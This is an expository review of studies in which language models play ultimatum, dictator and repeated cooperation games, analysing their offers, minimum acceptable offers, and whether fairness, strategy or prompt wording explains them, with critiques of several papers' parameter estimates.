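Each tenfold increase in the stakes lowered the average offer by 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3, and about 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It made no detectable difference to GPT-5 mini's offers and raised Gemma's by almost 6 points. People also offer a smaller share when the stakes are very high, which makes sense for a selfish proposer because responders then refuse less often.

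This explanation is less convincing when the results are separated by who was playing. DeepSeek's decline came almost entirely from the version where both players were AIs. Its fitted offer there fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000, while its offers to people hardly changed, even though people are the ones known to refuse less often at high stakes. Gemma's increase came mostly from its advice to people facing an AI. The fitted offer rose from 0% at $10 to 86% at $10,000, which would mean advising someone to offer an AI more than $8,000. None of the motives that economists propose for people would lead to that advice.

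The stakes and the players' identities together explain 84% to 94% of the variation in offers for DeepSeek, Gemma and the two Llamas, but 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. So most of these models respond consistently to details of the prompt, even where it's hard to see why.

Minimum acceptable offers also depended on the situation. Llama 3.2 accepted no less than half, except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted small amounts. Mistral's minimum was usually half but varied a lot. DeepSeek's and Gemma's minimums fell by around 6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the sum, while GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, whatever the sum.

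### How much the answers can bear

The two models with average offers above half are the two smallest. They may be more generous than the others, or just worse at the task. *LLM economicus?* (2024), an earlier attempt to measure inequity aversion in language models, screened out models that failed a competence test, and only six of nine passed for the ultimatum game. Araujo and Uhlig describe no such test, although they threw out answers that were incomplete or didn't add up.

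Discarding unusable answers could bias the sample. Gemma gave 1,600 usable offers, 100 for each version, but Llama 3.2 gave only 1,200 and Mistral 1,300. The losses were worse for minimum acceptable offers, where Llama 3.2 gave 597 usable answers and DeepSeek 710. DeepSeek's coefficients imply that it gave no usable minimums for one of the four pairings of players. Most models had to fit their answer and explanation into 200 tokens, or about 150 words. If a model ran over the limit more often when weighing fairness against money, the remaining answers would underrepresent those cases.

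The answer format may have caused some of the most extreme offers. Each proposer had to fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute". The prompt had just said that there was $10 "to distribute" between the two players, so a model could reasonably write that it would distribute all $10 and keep nothing. When the model is advising someone, it may also be unclear who would "keep" the money. Araujo and Uhlig checked that the two amounts added up to the total, but this would not catch either mistake, or a model that swapped the numbers.

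Llama 3.3 may have confused the share it kept with the share it gave away. When the responder was an AI, Llama gave away 97% when playing for itself and 3% when advising a person. Swapping the shares in one role would explain why these figures add up to about 100%, but a real difference between the roles could also produce them. At least some of the chatbots' generosity is intentional. In one explanation that Araujo and Uhlig quote, Mistral recommends keeping $1 and giving the other side $9 so that it will accept. Asking "How many dollars does the other player receive?" would have removed most of the doubt.

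The minimums have a similar weakness. Models had to answer with a number between 0 and 1, so 0.01 could mean one percent of the sum or one cent. This makes little difference for the smallest minimums, because either reading is close to payoff-maximizing play.

### Consumer chatbots and newer models

The extreme offers largely disappeared when Gu (2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average. They also offered people 4 to 25 percentage points more than they offered AIs, depending on the chatbot.

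Gu found that each chatbot set a minimum 11 to 26 points higher when answering for a person. In Araujo and Uhlig's data, five of the six models did the opposite on average, so it is risky to attribute either result to chatbots in general. Gu thinks that training with human feedback has led models to behave as if they were human. A simpler possibility is that the models have learned that people reject low offers, and advise people accordingly. That would not explain why the models offer more to people even when playing for themselves, but politeness or an attempt to avoid refusal would.

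The developer also mattered in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models in 38 games. Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50% in ultimatum games, and OpenAI's newest models in the sample offered less. This fits GPT-5 mini's low offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. If chatbots had learned about fairness only from the same human writing, we would expect smaller differences between developers, so later training probably matters a great deal.

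Each model's choices also vary less than people's do. MobLab's *How different AI Chatbots Behave?*, a summary of a benchmark of five chatbot families, reports that each model's choices cluster tightly and put more weight on fairness than people's choices do. When a group of people offers 40% on average, the group usually includes many equal splits and some much lower offers, whereas a chatbot with the same average may have offered 40% every time.

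For models released in the second half of 2026, the best evidence comes from bargaining tasks that resemble the ultimatum game. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol negotiate as buyer and seller. The seller first decided whether to spend money adapting a product to the buyer's needs. Under three of the five sets of rules, the buyer could then name a price that the seller had to accept or reject. The product was worthless to anyone else, so this step amounts to an ultimatum game over its value.

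In 864 games under those rules, the buyer offered 0 or 1 in all but two, for a product worth 10 or 30 (all in thousands of dollars). The sellers accepted every time. They also expected such offers, and never paid to adapt the product. One seller explained that the buyer would gain most by offering about nothing, "which I would accept".

These models can carry out the payoff-maximizing solution. It is less clear whether they would choose it in a plain ultimatum game, because the prompts told each one to maximize a company's profit. When Yao and colleagues removed that instruction in a second experiment, sellers still refused to adapt the product under rules that exposed them to a low price. So the instruction wasn't the only reason for their pessimism, though the business setting may itself have led them to treat hard bargaining as appropriate.

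OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also gave in during a negotiation where the other side could leave. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) had it divide food, water and firewood between two groups. Astra pointed out that moving one package of firewood would raise the groups' combined score from 40 to 42. The other group's leader threatened to leave, which would have given each group 5 points, and Astra accepted the 40-point split in all three test runs. Another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, did not give in to the same threat. Astra's reply compared combined scores, so its acceptance shows that it preferred a combined 40 points to 10, not that it was indifferent to how the points were shared.

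Some recent benchmarks use economic games to test how well models predict what people would do. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that general-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people differ from one another. A good score on this task is not evidence of a fairness norm, because a model may predict human offers well and still make quite different offers itself.

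### Accepting everything is not always self-interest

A model might accept very low offers because it is maximizing its payoff and any amount is better than nothing, or because it tends to say yes.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, divide 100 points. Average offers ranged from 20 to 60, and seven of the models averaged between 47 and 51. By his statistical test, only one model came within five points of the human average of 40. Because the proposers and responders were copies of the same model, many responders rarely saw a low offer. Bin Tareaf therefore showed every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, repeating each offer twenty times.

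He then changed the rules so that a responder who refused would receive 40 points. A payoff-maximizing responder should then refuse anything under 40. Only one model did this, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason before answering. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions. It took 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40, which no self-interested player would do. If Bin Tareaf had tested only the standard game, this model would have looked like a perfect payoff-maximizer.

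Qwen3-32B had no clear minimum in the standard game, but under the new rules it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although each acceptance lost it a few points. Bin Tareaf suggests it was reproducing the boundary people are known for, at around a third of the sum. That is plausible, but a model that is bad at the task could also arrive at a boundary slightly below 40 by calculating roughly.

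Not every model combined generous offers with low minimums. Gemma 2 offered 22 points on average and, as responder in the standard game, refused nearly every offer, including equal splits. Neither envy nor the mild form of spite described earlier can explain refusing an equal split, so the model most likely handled the responder's task badly.

### Gemma-7B's envy and guilt

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the difference between offering and accepting. They had Gemma-7B, a small, older Google model, divide sums of 2 to 10 units using whole-number offers, with 100 runs of each setup. Gemma's average offers were between 46% and 48% of the sum in the versions that gave the players a gender, a slight departure from a game with no character. In the neutral version, its minimum acceptable offer was close to 1 unit,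 so it accepted almost any positive amount.

Corazzini and colleagues used these choices to estimate an envy parameter of 0.454 and a guilt parameter of 0.542. They conclude that Gemma reverses the usual human pattern, in which being behind bothers people more than being ahead.

The envy estimate of 0.454 is too high for a responder who accepts any positive offer. If Gemma accepts 1 unit out of 10, it ends up 8 units behind. Accepting is then worth 1 − 8*a*, where *a* is its envy, and this is negative if *a* is above 0.125. A responder with an envy of 0.454 would refuse any offer below about 24%, including 1 unit out of any sum of 5 or more.

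Whole-number offers can produce an inflated estimate. Suppose a responder has no envy and would accept a hundredth of a unit. The smallest positive offer available is 1, so the experiment records a minimum of 1. Treating 1 as the exact point where the responder is indifferent gives

*a* = 1/(*N* − 2)

for a sum of *N* units. This is 1 when the sum is 3, 0.5 when it is 4, and 0.125 when it is 10. A sum of 2 gives no information, because an offer of 1 is then an equal split. The average for sums from 3 to 10 is 0.34, and the average for sums from 3 to 7 is 0.46.

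The calculation doesn't reproduce 0.454 exactly over the full range, and some of the minimums may have been higher than 1. But it shows that this design could produce an estimate of 0.34 for a responder with no envy. If Gemma did accept 1 unit out of 10, the true value could be anywhere from zero to 0.125. Larger sums, or offers in cents, would have narrowed that range.

A more basic problem is that the offers don't determine the guilt estimate of 0.542. Corazzini and colleagues derive it from the average offer, but any guilt above 0.5 leads to the same equal split. Fear of refusal could also produce these offers without any guilt.

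The average offer of 46–48% may fall short of half only because of rounding. A proposer who always splits the sum equally, rounding the offer down when the sum is odd, gives 1 out of 3, 2 out of 5, 3 out of 7 and 4 out of 9, and offers an average of 45.6% over sums from 2 to 10.

The experiment supports the claim that Gemma-7B has little or no envy, but it doesn't show how much guilt the model has. The claim that its guilt exceeds its envy depends on the assumption that it wasn't making generous offers to avoid rejection.

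### Generous offers beside low minimums

Offering half while accepting offers of almost nothing doesn't show that a chatbot disbelieves what it says about fairness. People also offer more than they would insist on receiving, and a self-interested player who thought low offers might be refused would make the same choices.

Offering half out of guilt while accepting very low offers conflicts with Fehr and Schmidt's version of inequity aversion, in which guilt (the dislike of being ahead) never exceeds envy (the dislike of being behind). A player who offers half purely out of guilt would have a guilt parameter above 0.5. Their envy parameter would then also be above 0.5, which makes their minimum acceptable offer more than 25%. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 have average minimums of only 10% and 12%. If guilt explains any equal splits they propose, it must be much stronger than their envy, which the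 theory rules out.

A fairness norm is harder to exclude. A chatbot that accepts 1% of the sum can't be following a rule to divide equally and refuse unequal offers, but it could be following a rule that covers only what it gives to others. It is consistent to hold oneself to a standard without punishing other people for missing it. But a chatbot that had merely learned to sound considerate would also make generous offers and accept small ones.

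The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because Araujo and Uhlig's minimums are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. Bin Tareaf's responders show that even accepting a real offer may not reflect a judgment that the money is worth having. Before treating a low minimum as a choice, researchers need to know that the model would refuse an offer when refusing pays more.

The strongest evidence against a single rule of fair division is that offers can change with who owns the money. Llama 3.3 gives away most of a sum when it plays for itself but little when it advises a person, and neither is close to an equal split. DeepSeek consistently offers people half, which fits a fairness norm better, but a prudent proposer would also offer half to someone who can refuse.

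## Whether offers change when the other player cannot refuse

The dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse, can help show whether a chatbot offers half out of fairness or to avoid refusal. A player who shares only for fear of refusal should give nothing as dictator, while one who follows a rule of equal division should give half in both games. Neither motive leads a player to give more as dictator than as proposer.

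The comparison is less useful when both offers are tiny. A selfish proposer who is sure the responder will accept anything offers the smallest amount possible, so offers in the two games may differ by a single cent.

### Ten models in both games

Polachek and colleagues ran both games on ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. They used the four stakes from the experiment in Indian villages and added a fifth stake, 200,000 rupees (about $2,400). Each prompt told the model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, the average that some of the villagers had earned in an earlier task. They ran every combination 150 times, so each model answered about 300 times per stake in each game. The model had to reply with one number, the amount for the other player, which left less room for confusion than the "keep" and "distribute" format that Araujo and Uhlig used.

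The table shows the average share each model gave, weighting the five stakes equally. The last column gives the number of stakes at which the model gave more as proposer than as dictator. Model names follow the paper's text, but its appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models the text calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

| Model | As dictator | As proposer | Stakes with more as proposer |
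|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | 4 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 5 of 5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | 0 of 5 |

Only the first five models generally offered more when the other player could refuse. Polachek and colleagues call these models strategically sophisticated and the other five unsophisticated.

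### Strategy, an equal split or neither

DeepSeek-R1 fits the strategic explanation best. It played almost exactly the textbook solution, giving nothing in nearly every run as dictator and most often offering one rupee as proposer.

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, also made some larger offers. In one run with 20 rupees at stake, its reasoning included the claim that people often reject offers below 20%, and it offered 5 rupees. In another run, its reasoning switched between offers of 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees because the instructions recommended the minimum but also told it to respond as a human would. Its reasoning included typical results from published experiments both times, so its strategy relied partly on recall.

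Opus 4.1's offers are also consistent with strategy, at least in direction, because they were higher when the other player could refuse. As dictator, it never gave more than 10% on average, and it gave nothing at the largest stake. As proposer, it offered between 8% and 37%. Its average offer was below 20% at three of the five stakes, and people often reject offers that low in the standard game.

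Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 look more like people, with mixed motives. When the receiver couldn't refuse, Gemini's average offer fell to about 60% of what it was when refusal was possible, and GPT-5.1's fell to about 75%. A weak fairness norm combined with fear of refusal would produce this partial drop.

GPT-5.1's average is misleading, however. As dictator it gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. As proposer it offered 43% of the 2,000 rupees and close to half at the other two stakes. None of the motives economists propose would make concern for fairness disappear at 2,000 rupees and return at 200,000.

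GPT-3.5 is harder to classify as strategic because, at the largest stake, it gave 16% as dictator and only 10% as proposer. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, had also compared the model's advice in the two games and found that the advice was insensitive to strategic risk.

None of the ten models offered about half in both games at every stake, as a rule of equal division would require. Among the models that gave more as dictator than as proposer, GPT-4o came closest, but its offers as proposer were still 11 percentage points lower on average.

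The remaining models fit neither explanation. Polachek and colleagues suggest that these models failed to distinguish a game with refusals from one without. But GPT-4 gave 49% in one game and 22% in the other, and a model that couldn't tell them apart should give about the same in both. Some difference between the prompts had a large effect on GPT-4, even if the model didn't understand the risk of refusal.

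One possible cause is the argument in the instructions. The ultimatum prompt kept the villagers' instructions, which nudge proposers toward low offers with the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator prompt includes only the statement that giving the minimum earns the most. If the longer argument has a stronger effect on a model, it would lower the model's offers in the ultimatum game, and the difference between the games would partly measure that effect.

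Another weakness of the dictator prompt is that it never states outright that the other player can't refuse, only that the money will be divided as the model proposes. It also calls the dictator "proposer" and, in one place, the receiver "the responder". But a model that mistook the dictator game for the ultimatum game would give similar amounts in both, so this can't explain why GPT-4 gave more than twice as much in the dictator game.

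A more charitable explanation is that the models apply a different norm to each game. Someone might think a low offer is acceptable if the other player can refuse it, but wrong if they can't. GPT-4's choices would fit that rule. Researchers could check whether people actually hold such a norm by using ratings like those Niszczota and Antoniou collected. Without that check, it's too easy to invent a norm that fits whatever a model does.

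As dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every run at three of the stakes, but exactly 20% at 2,000 rupees, where it offered 40% as proposer. It looks strategic only at that stake. Because Sonnet so often gave the same answer in every run, its results are closer to a handful of observations than to 3,000.

### Stakes, starting wealth and a repeated instruction

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered people a steadily smaller share as the stakes rose, as a selfish proposer might. Its offers fell from 6% of the smallest sum to nothing at the largest. Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8%, 14% and 13% as the sum grew. Kimi K1.5 offered one rupee out of 20 (5%) in every run, but an average of 19% when the sum was 2,000 rupees.

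Polachek and colleagues also estimated an overall trend for each model. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the villagers' offers by about 4.6 percentage points. The drop was about 2 points for Opus 4.1 and both Gemini models and close to zero for GPT-5.1, while GPT-4's offers rose slightly. But a single trend poorly summarizes offers that jump up and down, and the jumps are harder to reconcile with strategy than a weak trend would be.

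Starting wealth had no significant effect on the villagers. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered its offers by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and 4 for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. The effect on the other models was smaller, and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered one point more.

A rule of splitting the stake equally doesn't explain this drop, and a rule that counted earlier wealth would require a richer proposer to give more. Self-interest could explain it, because a player with savings can more easily risk a refusal. In that case, the effect should disappear at the largest stake, where 493 rupees is trivial by comparison. The published estimates use a single effect for all stakes, so they can't test this.

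The last variation added one sentence to the ultimatum prompt. Every prompt already began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and this version repeated the instruction just before asking for the offer. Offers rose by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1, 15 for GPT-4, 8 for DeepSeek-R1, 5 for GPT-4o and 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 hardly changed, GPT-3.5 offered slightly less, and Sonnet 4.5's offer dropped to 30% in every run.

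Polachek and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to wording rather than an ability to take account of how people behave. They argue that most of the models whose offers rose were already more generous than the villagers, so the reminder moved them further from human behavior. Their averages don't support this argument very well. The villagers offered 19% on average. Of the models that clearly raised their offers, only GPT-4o had been well above that figure, while GPT-4 and Opus 4.1 had been close to it and the other three far below.

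The models may instead have recalled how people play the standard game, where offers average about 40%. The regression coefficients imply that, with the repeated sentence, seven of the ten models offered between 30% and 46% on average. Opus 4.1's offers rose to about 40%. The models were still sensitive to wording, since the repeated sentence added no new information, but their offers moved toward a well-known human result rather than in random directions.

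The repeated sentence also makes the comparison of the two games less reliable. With the original prompt, Kimi K1.5 offered 5% as proposer, compared with 35% as dictator. With the repeated sentence, its implied offer as proposer was also about 35%. Polachek and colleagues did not add the sentence to the dictator prompt, so it isn't clear which models would still give more as dictator if both prompts had it. The finding that five of ten models behave strategically applies to one pair of prompts.

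### Changing what a gift is worth

A chatbot that always gives half as dictator may still not be trying to equalize the payoffs. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and found a stronger tendency toward fairness than in people. The model also cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In that game, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Brookins and DeBacker took these results as evidence about the preferences embedded in the model.

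Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated the dictator experiment with one change, multiplying donations by a factor so that a dollar given away could be worth more or less than a dollar to the recipient. In the ordinary game, giving half makes the payoffs equal, so a player who wants equality and a player who picks the midpoint make the same choice. When the factor is not one, these two players give different amounts.

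Suppose the dictator has $10 and gives away *x*, and the recipient receives *m* dollars for each dollar given. The payoffs are equal when

10 − *x* = *mx*, or *x* = 10/(1 + *m*).

If each dollar given from a $10 stake is worth $3 to the recipient, a gift of $2.50 leaves both players with $7.50. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator gives this amount if their guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of dollars the recipient gets for each dollar given, and otherwise gives nothing. This threshold is 0.5 in the ordinary game but only 0.25 when gifts are tripled. A more efficient transfer therefore makes inequity-averse dictators more willing to give, but those who were already giving half give less.

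Altruists respond differently, because they value the recipient's money whether or not the payoffs are equal. An altruist who values each dollar the recipient gets at 40 cents gives nothing in the ordinary game and everything when each donated dollar is tripled, since giving a dollar is then worth $1.20 to them. A player who cares only about the combined payoff gives everything whenever the multiplier *m* is above 1.

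| Value of each $1 given | Equalizes payoffs | Always gives half | Altruist (40 cents per dollar) | Maximizes the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $6.67 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | $5 | $5 | $0 | Any amount |
| $3 | $2.50 | $5 | $10 | $10 |

Dodivers and Rafai conclude that GPT-3.5's donations reflect a focal point (an option that stands out as the obvious choice) rather than a concern for fairness. GPT-4o's choices fit altruism better than inequity aversion. So the equal splits that Brookins and DeBacker observed probably didn't come from a preference for equal payoffs.

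A constant gift of half doesn't rule out every kind of altruism. Suppose a dictator gives equal weight to the logarithm of each player's money, so that an extra dollar matters less for a richer player. The multiplier then has no effect on the best gift, because ln(*mx*) = ln *m* + ln *x* and ln *m* doesn't depend on the gift *x*. This dictator always gives $5, with no preference for the midpoint itself.

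A rule about fair division might also apply to the amount the dictator hands over rather than the amount the recipient receives. A rating task like the one Krupka and Weber used could test whether people would regard a $5 gift as fair when it gives the recipient $15.

The focal-point explanation is still simpler, and GPT-3.5's other results fit it reasonably well. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, the prompt recommended the minimum, and the model gave away only 15% as dictator. This fits because an obvious default should be easy to displace by suggesting another answer. But people can be nudged too, as the villagers' low offers suggest, so yielding to the prompt isn't enough to show that a player has no fairness norm.

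GPT-4o gave 46% as dictator, when the other player could not refuse, but offered only 35% as proposer, when the other player could. Altruism doesn't explain this difference. An altruist has no reason to offer less when the other player can refuse, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

### How stable is an equal gift?

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how much dictator giving depends on details of the prompt. They wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each ten times on eight models. Then they varied one feature at a time: the amount, the unit, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything). The units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice.

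Most models usually split the amount equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models split it unequally, they tended to give more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 often gave away most of the sum, while Qwen 2.5, the smallest Qwen model reported here, kept more for itself more often than the others.

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave much more or less than half, whatever the amount or unit, as a rule of equal division predicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable. It gave more when the sum was larger, the reverse of the human pattern, and was far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". A norm about dividing money should not produce this difference, because the two words mean the same thing.

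Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" usually made little difference, but longer ones sometimes had an effect. The system prompts written for DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous, while the one written for Claude had little effect on any model. A researcher who tests a model without a system prompt may therefore get different results from someone using the same model in a company's app.

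Each model also converted its own written answer into the numbers that Einwiller and colleagues analyzed. A model that confused the share it kept with the share it gave could repeat the mistake at this step, so some of the most extreme gifts may be errors. Equal splits are more reliable, because swapping the two shares doesn't change them.

Einwiller and colleagues suggest several explanations for the equal splits, including a lack of self-interest and a reliance on fairness as a safe answer. Their experiment can't distinguish these from a fairness norm, but it does show that a chatbot can give half without the threat of refusal. DeepSeek-V3 consistently split equally, however, while DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in the other experiment. The two experiments used different models and different prompts, one neutral and the other recommending the minimum. A neutral prompt is an easy test of a fairness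 norm because nothing in it favors a different split.

### Cooperation when punishment is impossible

Affonso provides a similar test with repeated games in which players can cooperate or betray one another. The prompts stated that there would be ten rounds, and a partner cannot retaliate after the last one. A model that had cooperated only to avoid retaliation should therefore stop cooperating in the tenth round.

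Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the final round. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to under 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 56% to 57%, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 65% to 56%. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not reason backward from the end of the game. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a betrayal, so it may instead have been reciprocating its partner's last move, without any broader concern for fairness. The Claude models played only once against each scripted opponent in each game, which makes their percentages less precise.

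Two Claude models appear in both experiments, and the one that gave away less as dictator seems to have cooperated more in the final round. If the identifier in the appendix is correct, the model that gave away only 3% as dictator was Claude Opus 4.5, which still cooperated in most of Affonso's final rounds. Sonnet 4.5 gave away 41%, but its cooperation in the last round fell from 61% to 32%.

A rule of returning cooperation could explain why Opus treated the two situations differently, because the receiver in the dictator game has done nothing that Opus could reciprocate. The recommendation to give the minimum could also explain the difference, since Affonso's prompts described the payoffs without recommending a choice. Running the dictator game on Opus 4.5 without that recommendation would help separate the two explanations.

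## Rewording the game while keeping its payoffs

A model that follows a rule of equal division should still divide the money equally when the game is described differently, as long as the new description changes nothing that people consider relevant to fairness. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten open-weight models on a version of the dictator game, then described the same game as a rent negotiation and as a currency trade, keeping the payoffs the same. This method, called masking, was one of three ways they tried to change the models' offers, along with personas and a steering vector.

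### A dictator game with a harmless refusal

In Cook and colleagues' version of the dictator game, the other player can refuse the offer, unlike in the usual game, but a refusal doesn't hurt the proposer. Player A offers a share *p* of the pot. If Player B accepts, B gets *p* and A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything. If A offers $20 from a $100 pot, for example, A ends up with either $80 or $100, so A should offer nothing if A cares only about money. B has no reason to refuse, even out of envy or spite, because refusing only makes A richer.

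This rule makes the game easy to confuse with the ultimatum game. Microsoft's Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% because "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", which matters only if the proposer loses something when the other player refuses. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, but it too reasoned about whether the other player would accept.

As a check, Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which A divides the pot into two accounts and B picks one. If A is selfish, A should split the pot equally, because B will take the larger account. Most models gave answers close to half. The check is weak, though, because a model that answers "half" to everything would pass it.

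### Turning offers into guilt and envy

To estimate how much each model disliked inequality, Cook and colleagues used Fehr and Schmidt's theory, with its parameters for guilt (*b*) and envy (*a*). With a pot of 1, the value of an offer *p* to the proposer is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *b* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *a* × max(2*p* − 1, 0).

Guilt matters only for offers below half, and envy only for offers above half.

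A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the next step adds a random error to the value of each offer. The parameter *λ* sets the size of the error, and the model picks the offer with the highest total. For the type of error that Cook and colleagues assumed, the probability of an offer is

P(*p*) = exp(*v*(*p*)/*λ*) ÷ the sum of exp(*v*(*i*)/*λ*) over every possible offer *i*.

The possible offers are multiples of 10%. The model nearly always makes the offer with the highest value when *λ* is small, and chooses almost at random when *λ* is large. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the offers a model made, and the estimates are the values of *a*, *b* and *λ* that maximize it.

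Cook and colleagues report the estimates as natural logarithms. Phi 4's guilt estimate is 0.394, which converts to about 1.48 (e^0.394). The estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is −1.755, which converts to about 0.17.

With a guilt of 1.48, each extra 10% of the pot that Phi 4 gives away raises the value of its offer by about 0.20, up to half. Beyond that, the value falls, so an equal split is best. With a guilt of 0.17, each extra 10% lowers the value by about 0.07, so Maverick's best offer is zero. Because of the random error, though, Phi 4 would often miss its best offer. With its estimated *λ* of 0.31, the formula gives a 42% chance of offering exactly half and a 22% chance of offering 40%.

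Guilt estimates for seven other models range from 1.5 to 3.7. Gemma 3's parameters could not be estimated because its offers never varied from zero.

### Comparing the estimates with people's

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could estimate, except Maverick, shows more inequality aversion than people typically do. They compare their results with a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, whose averages convert to 0.42 for *α* and 0.49 for *β*. But Cook and colleagues use *α* for guilt, while Fehr and Schmidt use it for envy. If the meta-analysis follows Fehr and Schmidt, the comparison sets the models' guilt against people's envy, and the models' envy against people's guilt. Phi 4's guilt of 1.48 should then be compared with 0.49 and its envy of 1.82 with 0.42. Correcting the labels hardly changes the conclusion, because the two human figures are so close.

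A more serious problem is that the offers can't determine all three parameters, because the relative probabilities of different offers depend on only two ratios, (2*b* − 1)/*λ* below half and (1 + 2*a*)/*λ* above half. For example, a guilt of 1, an envy of 0.68 and a *λ* of 0.16 give the same probabilities for Phi 4 as the published values of 1.48, 1.82 and 0.31.

If envy can't be negative, any guilt above about 0.7 fits Phi 4's published estimates equally well, and any guilt from zero to about 0.46 fits Maverick's. The estimates therefore show whether a model's guilt is above or below 0.5, but not its size. Phi 4's guilt seems to be above the human average, but its envy could be zero.

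Phi 4's published guilt value, 1.48, is also above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. Taken literally, it means that keeping the whole pot is worth 1 − 1.48 = −0.48 to Phi 4, which is less than the zero it would get from destroying the pot.

### Playing the game or advising a player

Cook and colleagues worded the unmasked game in three ways. One prompt described Player A and Player B and asked the model to help A choose. Another gave the same description but told the model that it was Player A. In the third, the model divided the pot with the user. The table shows the offers implied by their regressions when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation. The table leaves out the size of the pot, which made almost no difference.

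| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
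| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models advised giving almost nothing but gave about half when they were players themselves. A single guilt parameter can't describe both behaviors. Scout's estimated guilt parameter of 2.6 implies equal splits, yet it advised Player A to give 1%.

Cook and colleagues attribute the change to the role the model is asked to play. But the adviser's prompt, unlike the other two, also included a reminder that Player A wanted "to get the highest possible number of points". The models may have been responding to that goal instead of to their role.

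This makes the adviser's version a useful test of whether models still recommend an equal split when given a competing goal. Scout and the Mistral Small models didn't, but OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 still recommended about half. A strong fairness norm could explain their answers, but so could a habit of answering 0.5 or a failure to work out that zero earns the most.

The two playing prompts are easier to compare because neither mentioned a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 gave 44% as Player A and 16% when dividing with the user, while Maverick gave 2% as Player A and 20% with the user. A rule of equal division doesn't explain either difference. A tendency to please the user could explain Maverick's offers but not Mistral's. The "Player A" prompt also called the situation a bargaining game, which may have led Mistral to draw on published experiments.

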